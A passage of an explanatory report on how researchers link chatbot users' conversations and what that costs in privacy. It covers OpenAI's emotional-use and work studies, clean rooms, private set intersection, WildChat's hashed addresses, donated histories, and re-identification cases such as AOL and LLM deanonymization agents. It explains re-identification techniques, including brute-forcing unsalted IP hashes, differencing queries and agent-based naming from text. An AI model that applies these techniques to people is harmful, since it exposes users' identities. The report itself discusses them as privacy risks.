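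Linking can also join requests from different tasks by mistake. Every user of an app may start with the same long instructions, and two of them may then type "fix the tests". The provider has to wait until two requests share something more distinctive before it treats them as one task.

Matching also reduces privacy, because it links users whose developers deliberately left out identifiers. Plain hashes of messages have the same weakness as plain hashes of email addresses, so the provider would need a keyed hash. It could destroy the key each day, but tasks that ran past midnight would then be split in two.

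### Guessing from time and network address

The last resort is to guess which requests belong together from their timing and origin. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) covers 14.44 million searches that agents sent to a research search engine over six months. The searches came from only 558 network addresses, about 26,000 per address, so an address clearly didn't represent one task or even one person. Time gaps between searches weren't enough either, because an agent may send several searches at once and several agents may share an address.

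The researchers therefore also used the topic. They used a language model to label whether the two searches in each of about 200,000 pairs belonged to the same task, then trained a smaller classifier on those labels. They added each new search to the best-matching session from the same address, or started a new session if none matched well enough or more than ten minutes had passed. This produced 3.97 million sessions.

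The classifier matched the language model's labels on 94% of held-out pairs, but errors accumulate over a long task. If each link independently had a 94% chance of being correct, a ten-step session with nine links would be entirely correct only about 57% of the time. Ning and colleagues also read 100 random sessions and found that each had a single objective, apart from four unusually long ones they excluded. This suggests that separate tasks were rarely merged, but the check would not reveal tasks that were wrongly split, because half of a task also has a single objective.

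The choice of time limit matters more for software than for people. In logs from an online shop, *Beyond Bot Labels* (2026) found that the 30-minute limit used in earlier work gave 66% fewer sessions than its own 15-minute limit for web crawlers, but only 8% fewer for ordinary browsers. Crawlers aren't AI agents, but the difference is a good reason not to apply a rule designed for human visitors to automated traffic.

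Guessing also sacrifices a lot of privacy for such uncertain links, because the analyst needs network addresses and has to let software read what people asked. Linking by a random session label requires neither.

### Proposals for standards

Several proposals from 2026 would make agents' records more complete. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes one log per session, containing the prompts, the model's reasoning, its replies, all tool use and, optionally, a stable agent identifier. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, goes further by linking every action to an agent, an owner, a session and a task in a record that makes tampering detectable. McCarthy-Howe (2026), in *vCon Agent Session*, proposes a format for recorded sessions with sections on consent and redaction. The last two are not adopted standards but Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months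 unless renewed.

These proposals are mainly about accountability, where it helps to know who owns an agent. Measurement requires much less information. To measure how long agents work without a human, a provider needs only a random label that lasts for one task. Yet engineers sometimes link requests over far longer periods just to study how to run models efficiently. For example, *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) accompanies a public release of records on 6.12 billion requests over a year, with anonymised user identifiers.

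Even a curve like Anthropic's for auto-approval wouldn't require a lasting identifier. The agent's software could count sessions on the user's own computer and send only a broad band, such as "50 to 100 earlier sessions", with a new random label for each session. The provider could then compare beginners with experienced users without being able to join anyone's sessions by their labels. But to tell whether the experienced users had changed or had always behaved that way, it would have to follow the same accounts over time.

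## Following accounts over time: OpenAI's studies of emotional use and of work

OpenAI followed accounts in this way for a 2025 study with the MIT Media Lab. They wanted to find out whether ChatGPT users, particularly those who talked to it aloud, were becoming emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI analysed what users were already doing on the platform, while the Media Lab led a four-week trial with volunteers.

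### Turning conversations into labels

Phang and colleagues built 25 automated classifiers, each of which used a language model to answer one question about a conversation. Five covered broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 covered narrower questions, such as whether the user was seeking emotional support or whether ChatGPT had called the user "sweetie". If a broad classifier detected its theme, the software ran the related narrower ones. Otherwise it skipped them and recorded their answers as no. Most conversations had little emotional content, so this saved a lot of computing.

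The software made about 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation. (OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the scale as nearly 40 million "interactions", which seems to count every classification as an interaction.)

The study kept only the labels and none of the conversation text. A user's record for one day might show that three of four conversations suggested loneliness and that ChatGPT used a pet name in one of them. OpenAI stored these labels under its internal identifier for the user, so researchers could put each user's days in order.

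The study compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version. The control group was a random sample. Users joined the heavy group if they ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day, and they stayed in it until the study ended. The group therefore grew day by day, and it included both people who talked to ChatGPT for hours every day and people who had one day of unusually heavy use. The classifiers worked only in English, so the main analysis covered the roughly 6,000 heavy users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. OpenAI followed them over three months.

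OpenAI also showed both groups a short survey and linked the 4,076 responses to users' identifiers. The comparison of survey answers with conversation labels covers only the roughly 400 respondents who used mostly English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend showed more emotional cues in their conversations, which is some evidence that the classifiers were measuring something real. But the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed anyone who used only the app, and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

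### What the trend lines could show

Most heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, often in less than 1% of their conversations. Among the top tenth, the classifiers fired regularly, and for a few users they fired in more than half of their conversations.

The researchers fitted a trend line to the share of a user's daily conversations that triggered a classifier. They did this only for users with at least 14 days of use, about half of the heavy group.

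OpenAI began following people only after they had become heavy users, which makes the mostly flat or falling lines less reassuring. If someone's dependence built up over the summer and levelled off in October, the study would have recorded a flat line. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that starting at that point could bias the results. Following a random sample of new accounts from their first day would capture the build-up, but very few of those people would become heavy users, so OpenAI would have to keep emotional labels on many others to find them.

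The same rule could also produce falling lines. If someone enters the top 1,000 because they talked to ChatGPT for hours after a breakup, their emotional cues will probably decline as the crisis passes, whatever ChatGPT does. This is regression to the mean, in which extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Phang and colleagues suspected the same effect in the trial, where participants who started with the least social contact tended to gain some and those who started with the most tended to lose some.

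The study also analysed only voice conversations, so someone who began typing their most personal messages instead of speaking them would appear to be growing less attached. For users whose cues did rise, OpenAI knew too little about their lives to tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something else that had happened to them was the cause.

### Why labels are sensitive without the text

Keeping only labels is an important protection, because nobody who obtained the study's records could read what someone had said about their marriage. But the labels covered loneliness, dependence and fear of addiction, and they were stored under identifiers that lead back to real accounts. The researchers sorted users by how often each classifier fired to draw their charts. Anyone who could also look up the accounts could use that ranking to list the loneliest heavy users by name.

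Labels are in some ways easier to misuse than text. Reading three months of one person's conversations could take days, but someone with access to the labels can use a single query to find everyone whose dependence score is rising.

Labels can also be wrong. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of conversations, a user with 200 conversations has about an 87% chance of receiving at least one false label. These errors have little effect on comparisons of groups, and Phang and colleagues treat the labels as descriptive statistics, not as precise judgments of individual conversations. But a false label could do a lot of harm to a user if an employee or a court looked up their record, especially because the study's records contain no text that would show the mistake.

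An appendix on privacy describes how OpenAI restricted its use of the links. OpenAI selected the heavy group by message count alone. It analysed the control group's survey answers only in aggregate, and joined answers to conversation labels only for heavy users. It did not use the identifier to add any other information about the account. These limits are sensible, but they depend on OpenAI keeping to them and don't make the records any harder to trace. The appendix mentions no separate pseudonym for the study and no date for deleting the labels.

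A random code for each user would have served the research just as well, and OpenAI could have destroyed the table linking codes to accounts after the three months. It could then have deleted the daily labels once it had calculated each user's trend lines.

Researchers who keep no text can't go back to the conversations with new questions. OpenAI later wrote a second set of 53 classifiers but ran them only on conversations from the trial.

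### The trial with volunteers

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave each a new ChatGPT account, and offered $100 to those who used it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and filled in the questionnaires. The 981 people who completed the study held 31,857 conversations, about 32 each.

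The researchers randomly assigned each participant one version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one kind of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

| | Platform study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| People followed | About 6,000 heavy voice users | 981 volunteers |
| Period | Three months | 28 days |
| Joined for each person | Conversation labels, plus survey answers for some | Conversations, regular questionnaires, and details such as age and gender |
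| Basis for using the data | OpenAI's general data policy | Informed consent to individual analysis |
| Set by the researchers | Nothing | The version of ChatGPT and the type of topic |

The results on voice show most clearly why random assignment matters. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations from the platform, voice conversations triggered most of the emotional classifiers between 3 and 10 times as often as text. But in the trial, voice users did not clearly show more emotional cues than text users, and when Fang and colleagues counted by message, text users showed the most. The difference on the platform probably arose because people who want an emotional conversation choose to have it by voice, not because talking aloud makes people more emotional. Following the same accounts for longer wouldn't have revealed this, because users would still have chosen when to talk and when to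 type.

At the end of the trial, neutral-voice users scored 0.07 points lower than text users on emotional dependence, and engaging-voice users 0.11 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5. These differences are small, and they come from comparing people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. But the version people used affected that time. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16, so adjusting for time gives up part of the benefit of random assignment. The trial first measured dependence after a week of use, so it missed any change in the first few days.

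Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. But they chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused this. It also can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every group had a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, possibly because of the holidays or the season.

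A trial of this size also includes very few of the users who most worry safety researchers. If 0.15% of users show heightened emotional attachment in a given week, as OpenAI later estimated, a random group of 981 would include one or two of them. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the required minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. In the platform study, OpenAI could find extreme users but had almost no other information about them. Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking heavy users for consent, much as some outside researchers ask people to donate their chat histories.

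### Joining accounts to employment records

For their study of how people use ChatGPT, Chatterji and colleagues wanted to compare users by education and occupation. OpenAI didn't have this information, so the researchers worked with an outside vendor that had gathered employment information from public sources for about 130,000 users.

OpenAI and the vendor combined their data in a data clean room, a computing environment that runs approved calculations on both sets of records without letting either party view or export the other's. OpenAI contributed labels for users' messages, such as whether a message was related to work. Software removed personal details from the messages before classifying them, and no researcher read them. The vendor contributed each person's industry, broad occupation, seniority, company size and highest degree.

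The researchers wrote each analysis as a program, which a committee of six coauthors and then the vendor had to approve. The vendor accepted a program only if every result covered at least 100 users. For example, if the data included 99 anaesthesiologists, the program had to leave them out or merge them into a larger group such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted the employment data when the study ended.

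Reviewing the programs also guards against singling out one person by comparing two queries, which a minimum group size can't prevent by itself. If one query covers 101 lawyers and another covers the same lawyers except one, subtracting the second result from the first reveals the omitted lawyer's data. A reviewer who sees both programs can refuse the second.

According to the economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with graduate education. For people in computer-related occupations, it was 57%. Chatterji and colleagues caution that users with employment data may not represent other users. People with detailed professional profiles online are probably easier to find than cleaners or unemployed people.

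The same method would work less well for rare harms. If 0.15% of the 130,000 users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week, that would be 195 people, and at most one occupation could include 100 of them. The vendor could still report the percentage affected in each large occupation, but only if the 100-user rule applied to everyone in the occupation rather than just the affected users.

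The clean room kept individual employment records from the researchers, but it didn't let users choose whether those records were joined to their messages. Chatterji and colleagues excluded anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and a Harvard ethics board approved the study. Still, someone who had never told ChatGPT their job could have had it joined to their messages over a period of up to 14 months.

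### Matching records without exchanging lists

Before two companies can analyse their records together, they have to work out which records belong to the same person. Chatterji and colleagues don't explain how this was done for the clean room. The usual method is to match on something both companies hold, such as an email address. If OpenAI handed over its users' addresses, the vendor would learn who uses ChatGPT. Plain hashes of the addresses would barely help, because the vendor could hash likely addresses and look for matches.

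Private set intersection is a family of cryptographic methods for finding the entries that two lists share without revealing the rest. One common version relies on the fact that the order in which you raise a number to two powers doesn't matter. For example, (5³)⁷ and (5⁷)³ are both 5²¹. It works like this:

1. Both companies use the same public rule to turn each email address into a number.
2. OpenAI picks a secret power, raises all its numbers to that power, and sends them to the vendor. The vendor does the same with its own list and its own secret power.
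3. Each company raises the numbers it received to its own secret power. Every address has now gone through both powers, so an address on both lists gives the same final number.
4. The vendor sends back OpenAI's numbers, and OpenAI compares them with the vendor's.

Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that keeps anyone from feasibly working out the secret power from the results. Without that power, neither company can test guesses against the other's list, as it could with plain hashes. OpenAI learns which of its users are on both lists if the vendor returns the numbers in their original order, but only how many such users there are if the vendor shuffles them first.

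Private matching doesn't stop a company from lying about its own list. In a version where the vendor learns the matches, it could find out whether a particular politician uses ChatGPT by adding the politician's address to its list. Private matching also doesn't limit what happens after the match, so the companies still need rules on which queries they allow.

### Using a person's other account

In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) used a simpler source of information on users' jobs. People who sign up for ChatGPT Business, a version for companies, can state their department and role. Chin and Richmond linked those details to the same people's individual ChatGPT accounts, then used software to classify over 800,000 work-related messages that US users had sent from those accounts.

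About 61.5% of the messages concerned generic tasks such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned tasks typical of the user's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned tasks typical of another occupation. So about 44% of the messages about specialised work concerned another occupation's tasks. Designers, for example, often asked for help with marketing and engineering.

OpenAI needed no vendor for this, so no other company could learn who uses ChatGPT. Job details that users supplied themselves are probably more accurate than a match with public records. But no outside party had to approve the analysis, and the report mentions neither a clean room nor a minimum group size. Its smallest group contained 197 messages, which could have come from far fewer than 197 people.

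The study also linked business and individual accounts that people may have kept separate on purpose. Someone who uses one at the office and the other at home may not expect OpenAI to connect them, even for statistics. OpenAI lacked this kind of link in the Tumbler Ridge case, though it was presumably much easier to make here, since these users had no reason to hide.

OpenAI moved away from linking messages to accounts in Signals, the regular series of statistics that continues the usage study. The series now includes messages sampled up to September 2026 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, 2026). For data up to December 2025, OpenAI removed personal details from each message and separated the message from the user's account before classifying it, according to an earlier version of its *Download data and methodology*. Researchers can therefore count messages but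 not people. OpenAI also added random noise to the published figures.

Other figures still require some linking. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* calculates the share of users who speak each language, among people active in the seven days before the start of each month. It defines each person's main language as the one they used in the most messages, which software can determine only by reading several of that person's messages together.

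### Estimates that need only a week of links

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of the share of users who show signs of a mental health crisis also use a one-week window. The article *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied them to 800 million weekly users, which gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI counted some users in both groups.

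With problems this rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it gives no error rates for the estimates. Linking messages by user makes the problem worse because one wrongly flagged message is enough to count someone. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, about 0.026% of users would be counted by mistake each week. That is more than a third of OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania.

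A longer window would add errors. Over four weeks, the same error rate would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users, more than the whole weekly estimate. One remedy is to count only people with at least two flagged messages. If errors were independent, fewer than one user in a million would then be counted by mistake over four weeks. But errors often aren't independent; for example, a novelist writing about a manic character could set off the classifier every day. The rule would also miss people who mention suicide only once.

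For a weekly count, OpenAI needs to recognise a user's messages for only seven days. A keyed hash with a new key every Monday would be enough, but nobody could then tell whether the same users appeared in different weeks. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the total for a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are always the same people, to 7.8%, if they are different people every week.

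OpenAI could narrow that range by following only a random sample of accounts. In a sample of one million, about 1,500 would show such signs in a given week. If OpenAI kept the same pseudonyms for that sample for a few months, it could count how many of the 1,500 showed signs again. The pseudonyms of the other 799 million users would still change every week.

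## Chat histories given by participants and published datasets

OpenAI can follow a sample of ChatGPT accounts from week to week because it runs the service. To link conversations from the same person without that access, outside researchers can group the conversations in a public dataset using clues such as network addresses, or they can ask people to share their chat histories.

### Grouping WildChat conversations by network address

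The Allen Institute for AI built WildChat by offering free use of OpenAI's models on a public website in exchange for permission to collect the conversations. Users didn't need an account, so the dataset has no usernames. For each conversation, it includes a hashed IP address, the user's country and state, and the request headers, which are details a browser sends automatically, such as its version and preferred language. Anyone who downloads the dataset can group conversations by hashed address and put them in order.

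Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied only the first message of each of 139,535 WildChat conversations from 7,955 presumed users. They separated what the user wanted from the wording used to ask for it. Users settled into habits of wording within a few conversations, and those whose early wording was more varied kept using WildChat for longer. The second finding may reflect how individuals behave, but an office whose staff share one address, and so count as one user, would show the same pattern, because several people vary their wording more than one person does and are less likely to all stop at once.

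People often share IP addresses. A university may send all its traffic through a few of them, and mobile networks often put many customers behind one. A person's address also changes when they go from home wifi to a connection on the train, and many home routers get a new address from time to time. The main analyses by Zhu and colleagues covered 2,032 "core" users, who needed at least 10 conversations and activity spanning at least 15 days. Someone whose address changes every few days can't meet that rule, however often they come back.

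After Hicke and Tomlinson removed the addresses that looked shared, 2,522,330 WildChat conversations remained from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 each. This low average could mean that most people tried WildChat once, or that the same people kept returning from new addresses. The number of addresses also jumps late in the data, when software was sending large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, so some addresses didn't belong to people chatting.

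A more serious gap for safety is that the largest public release contains only conversations that weren't flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of chatbot response times. If someone's messages grew steadily more threatening, their published history would be missing the conversations a safety researcher most needs to see.

### What a hashed address gives away

Addresses in the older IPv4 format have 32 bits, so there are only about 4.3 billion of them. At the speed assumed earlier for guessing email addresses, an attacker could hash them all in under half a second and then look up the address behind any unsalted hash. A salt would help only if the institute kept it secret.

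Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildVis* that hashing protects users' privacy while letting researchers link their conversations, but they mention neither a salt nor a key. The published codes are 64 characters long, which is equally consistent with a plain SHA-256 hash and a keyed one. Anyone who knows the IP address they used WildChat from could find out which it is by hashing that address and comparing the result with the code on their own conversation. If there is a key, the institute could destroy it once collection ends without any loss to researchers.

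A key wouldn't hide when people chatted, though, because the dataset gives the time of each reply to the second. An employer whose network logs show which laptop was connected to WildChat at those times could match an employee to a conversation without using the hash.

In WildVis, a public search tool for chat datasets, a single quoted phrase can be enough to find everything else that its writer sent from the same address. Deng and colleagues searched for a phrase that an earlier study had quoted from a journalist who was using a chatbot to rewrite other people's articles. The search returned one conversation, and clicking on its hashed address brought up all 15 that the earlier study had analysed.

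They also searched for "Visa Officer" among conversations containing personal information. Several results came from one address, whose user seemed to work for an immigration firm and had pasted in sensitive details about clients. The user had agreed to WildChat's terms, but the clients presumably knew nothing about it.

### Asking people for their histories

*AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) collected chat histories directly from 82 American adults, who exported their 2025 conversations from ChatGPT, Claude or both and uploaded them to the project's website between December 2025 and February 2026. In return, each received a humorous report on their year with AI, modelled on Spotify's annual listening summaries.

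The AI-Wrapped participants contributed 48,495 conversations, an average of 591 each. Because each participant supplied their own history, researchers didn't have to guess which conversations came from the same person. In WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson discarded every IP address with more than 161 conversations as a probable shared network. That rule would have excluded an AI-Wrapped participant with an average number of conversations if they had all come from one address.

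Software replaced email addresses, phone numbers and the names of people, places and organisations with generic placeholders before any text went to a language model. Participants could also review their data and delete any part of it. The researchers then removed the chatbot's replies, blocks of code and very short messages, and cut long messages to 400 characters. They sent the rest to an OpenAI model under a zero-data-retention agreement and kept only the model's analysis. A second AI company therefore still processed the conversations of participants who had uploaded Claude histories.

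The remaining analysis listed each person's main topics, their "red flags" and "green flags", and how they talked to the AI. Such a profile is sensitive for the same reason as OpenAI's loneliness labels, and the researchers can no longer check it against the conversations.

Sixteen participants had more than 1,000 conversations in the year, which the study counted as heavy use. Existential and emotional themes were among the main topics for 15 of them (94%), compared with 62 of all 82 participants (76%) and 5 of the 11 lightest users. Fang and colleagues suggest that long use may turn AI from a tool into something closer to a thinking partner. But they summarised each person's year as a whole, so heavy users may have been just as philosophical in January as in December. They had also asked the model to look for "the existential layer beneath the tasks", which may have influenced its list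 of topics, and one of the groups counted as existential was about debugging software.

The model flagged 73% of the study's participants for relying too much on AI to manage their emotions and work. This figure is nearly useless as an estimate of dependence, because the model had to name three red flags for every participant, including any who had no real problem. Heavy users received this flag slightly less often (10 of 16) than everyone else (50 of 66), which is about two fewer heavy users than if the rates had been the same.

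Even with all these protections, people hesitated to share their chats, and participants worried about being judged. Removing names does little to ease that fear, since a reader can think badly of someone without knowing who they are. The fear had some basis in this case, because the researchers had instructed the model to be "witty, slightly ruthless", although they also told it to avoid very shameful experiences. Practical obstacles also put people off, since exporting a chat history is cumbersome with some providers and impossible with others.

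### Panels, interviews and published relationships

Studies can recruit many more participants by paying them through a commercial panel. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) used the histories of 2,626 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini, who wrote more than 1.1 million prompts between July and October 2025, or about 420 each. Measure Protocol, a data company, recruited and paid the participants, who chose whether to contribute their histories. The researchers received the conversations without direct identifiers, kept them on restricted systems and published only aggregate results.

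Wang and colleagues wanted to know when people struggle to follow answers about money and health, so they looked for users who repeated a question or asked for clarification. They cut long histories into separate conversations wherever the topic seemed to change, and compared those conversations with one another. They therefore made little use of the links between one person's conversations. The same panel could also be used to study how people's use changes over the four months.

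A company can also interview its own users and link their answers. Anthropic Interviewer is a research tool that surveys people on Claude's consumer plans. For sessions since 23 March 2026, Anthropic may analyse one person's answers from several studies together to see how their views change. It may also combine the answers with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude, and share them with outside researchers or journalists, depending on what the participant chose during the session. Someone who answers questions about work in April and about loneliness in October might not expect Anthropic to analyse both sets of answers together.

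Neither AI-Wrapped nor the panel study published its participants' chat histories. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) published those of ten people who had each talked to the same AI companion app for between 36 and 120 days, a total of 27,218 messages. All ten consented to the release. A language model paraphrased every message and replaced names and other identifiers with surrogates, invented substitutes that stay the same throughout.

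Replacing names consistently makes the result usable, because it in effect gives each friend and relative a pseudonym. Suppose a participant writes that Maria has stopped speaking to Tom, and a month later that she has forgiven him. With placeholders like those in AI-Wrapped, a reader can't tell whether the same two people made up. If Maria is always replaced with Elena and Tom with Mark, the reader can see that they did.

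Only 3.4% of the participants' messages depended on anything outside the current exchange, but when one did, the furthest message it depended on was typically 2,157 messages back. An excerpt of a few hundred messages would usually have missed it. That distance probably reflects the longest relationships most, because two of the ten participants account for 73% of all the messages.

### What consent buys and what it costs

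With consent, researchers can collect information that no provider has. A participant can contribute histories from two competing companies, fill in questionnaires about loneliness, as people did in the trial with MIT, or agree to see a clinician. A clinical assessment would help most with questions about delusions or suicide, where researchers otherwise depend on what someone typed. RealCompanion includes a therapy-style note on each participant, but a language model wrote the notes and the participants never reviewed them, so they can't replace a clinical assessment.

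The obvious drawback is that the samples are small, as in the trial with MIT. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate of heightened emotional attachment, a panel of 2,626 ordinary users would include about four affected users, and a group of 82 would usually include none.

Self-selection is harder to fix because a larger sample doesn't remove it. Suppose 10% of all users depend heavily on a chatbot. If they are half as willing as other users to share their histories, they will make up about 5% of participants. If they are twice as willing, perhaps because they worry about their use and want a report on it, they will make up about 18%. An outside researcher who sees only the participants can't tell which happened. AI-Wrapped recruited through social media, and 72% of its participants were under 35. Self-selection also affects WildChat, whose users are mostly developers or people in IT, and whose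 anonymity may attract conversations they would avoid elsewhere.

The provider has records of both the people who agreed to share their chats and the people who didn't. It could run the same classifiers on both groups and publish only the two averages, so outside researchers could see how unusual their volunteers are. The provider couldn't easily correct for a participant who deletes embarrassing chats before uploading the rest.

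People who appear in someone else's chats face a different risk, because they never had the chance to refuse. AI-Wrapped protected them fairly well by removing names and keeping only summaries. Surrogates protect them only while the participant stays unidentified. A reader who knows who the participant is can tell who their sister is, even if the chat calls her Elena instead of Maria.

### Can surrogates protect someone with a distinctive story?

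Suppose a participant tells the companion that she is training as a midwife, that her sister has had a kidney transplant, and that she moved abroad in the same spring. If those facts were unrelated and true of one adult in 1,000, one in 5,000 and one in 200, about one adult in a billion would match all three. Surrogates would replace the names of the sister, the hospital and the town but leave the three facts in place. A cousin, colleague or former partner who already knows those facts could recognise her from them, while a stranger would need some way to look them up.

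Message timing can also help identify a participant. RealCompanion shifts all of a participant's dates by the same number of days, from 60 to 359 in either direction, and keeps the time of day and every interval exact. That leaves only 600 possible shifts. A reader who can work out the real date of one message, for instance because it mentions New Year's Eve, can date all the participant's other messages. An acquaintance who remembers that the job interview came nine days after the funeral could recognize the participant without knowing the real dates.

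Rewriting defends against the phrase search that worked on WildChat, since someone with a screenshot of one message won't find the same words in the release. But a search by meaning might still find the message. Behnam and colleagues also kept each person's communication style, and they concede that removing identifiers "does not remove authorship". They write that their datasheet reports what an attacker could recover from the files, but it contains no such figure. An ethics committee at the company that runs the app approved the release, and no independent board reviewed it.

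Consistent surrogates therefore protect participants mainly against strangers who search for names. To hide a distinctive story from people who know it, researchers would have to change details such as the illness, the job and the time between events. Those changes would spoil the data for many uses, because researchers studying how someone came to depend on a companion need to know what was happening in that person's life at the time. For histories like these, restricted access like that given to Wang and colleagues is probably safer than publication, however carefully someone rewrites the messages.

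## How linked histories reveal who someone is

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published three months of its users' web searches for academics to study. It replaced the users' names with a number for each account. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), the file contained 21,011,340 searches from 657,426 accounts, or about 32 per account.

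User 4417749 had made hundreds of searches, including for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a local subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, Barbaro and Zeller (2006) traced the searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers.

None of those searches identifies her by itself. Reporters could find her because the number showed that one person had made all of them. If AOL had given every search its own random number, researchers could still have counted how often people searched for each topic, but the reporters would have struggled to find her searches among 21 million others. The number did further harm once a few harmless searches had led to her name, because it linked her name to hundreds of other searches, on subjects from her dog to bipolar disorder.

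AOL said the data came from an internal research system that didn't record users' screen names. This is a common precaution for internal research, but it did little to protect users' identities once the linked searches were public. AOL took the file down within days, but other people had already copied it.

### Why a few facts are enough

Each linked record can add a fact about its author, which shrinks the group of people the records could describe. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) uses the term "anonymity set" for a group of people who look the same to an attacker. If the attacker guesses once for each member of a group of four, each guess has a 25% chance of being right, so one guess is right on average. One guess is also right on average in a group of any other size, so the share of people an attacker can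 expect to identify correctly is the number of groups divided by the number of people.

Suppose a chatbot's users are spread evenly across 20 towns, 50 occupations, 10 age bands, 50 hobbies and 50 employers, and that these facts are unrelated.

| Facts joined for each user | Possible combinations | Identified among 1,000 users | Identified among 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 20 | 2% | 0.002% |
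| Town and occupation | 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| Town, occupation and age band | 10,000 | 95% | 1% |
| The same, plus hobby | 500,000 | Over 99% | 43% |
| The same, plus hobby and employer | 25 million | Over 99% | 98% |

Three facts identify nearly everyone in the small group but almost nobody in the large one. Two more facts, which might come from two more conversations, are enough to identify nearly everyone in the large group too. A typical person is harder to identify than in this example because real facts overlap (knowing that someone is a student already narrows down their age), but someone with a rare job is easier to identify.

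The size of the group matters when judging experiments. Under Rocher and colleagues' model, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. How quickly success falls depends on the data. Location records are very distinctive, and *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* puts the risk at 22% or more.

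### Naming people from what they write

Details such as towns and occupations are scattered through the text of chat histories rather than listed in columns. For a long time this gave people some protection, because someone had to read the text to find them. Language models can now do much of this work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and asked an AI agent to identify them. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for 86, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they had probably been less guarded than people who want to stay anonymous.

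The team also tested the agent on interviews Anthropic had published with scientists about how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted names and some other details. From 33 interviews that covered past research, the agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine names correct and found that the transcripts contradicted the other two, though they couldn't fully verify either group.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested a different agent on the same collection of interviews and confirmed six identities. Their measure, the Confirmed Linkage Count, is the number of cases in which the agent names a specific person and the researchers can support that name with public evidence that fits the text. Narrowing the search to one laboratory isn't enough. The count can't be turned into a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the interviewees were identifiable.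 It also ignores wrong names, so an agent that named six people correctly and 60 wrongly would still score six.

Ko and colleagues also used the AOL file. They selected 40 long search histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. The agent identified ten of the 40. The rate for ordinary AOL users would be lower, since the researchers chose these histories because they contained identifying clues.

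Their test on ChatGPT logs used data closer to what AI companies hold, but its result is harder to interpret. The researchers had 1,916 conversations from a group of at most 12 people, with no record of who had written which. A language model picked out 30 that seemed relevant to privacy, and the researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths. They then gave all 30 to the agent at once. The agent named one person, who did belong to the group.

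This doesn't mean that one user in 30 is identifiable, because the 30 conversations could have come from 12 people or from one. The agent may also have combined clues from several people, since clues from colleagues with the same employer and research field would all point to the same small group. So the test is good evidence that masking names can fail, but we can learn little from it about how much risk comes from linking one person's conversations.

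Removing the identifier that links someone's records may not be enough, because software can sometimes restore the link from the text. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments into two sets, written a year apart, and had software match them by content. Among 10,000 candidates, it found the right match for about a third of users, and 99% of the matches it made were correct. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps apart. Even so, if a developer rotates keys every month but the provider keeps the text, it may be possible to use that text to link a person's March pseudonym to their April one.

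Identifying a user sometimes requires no inference. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined AI chat platforms that leak the context of conversations to outside tracking companies, whose cookies can link one conversation to the next. On eight of 13 such platforms, at least one tracking company could also connect the conversation to the user's registered email address.

### Inferring traits without a name

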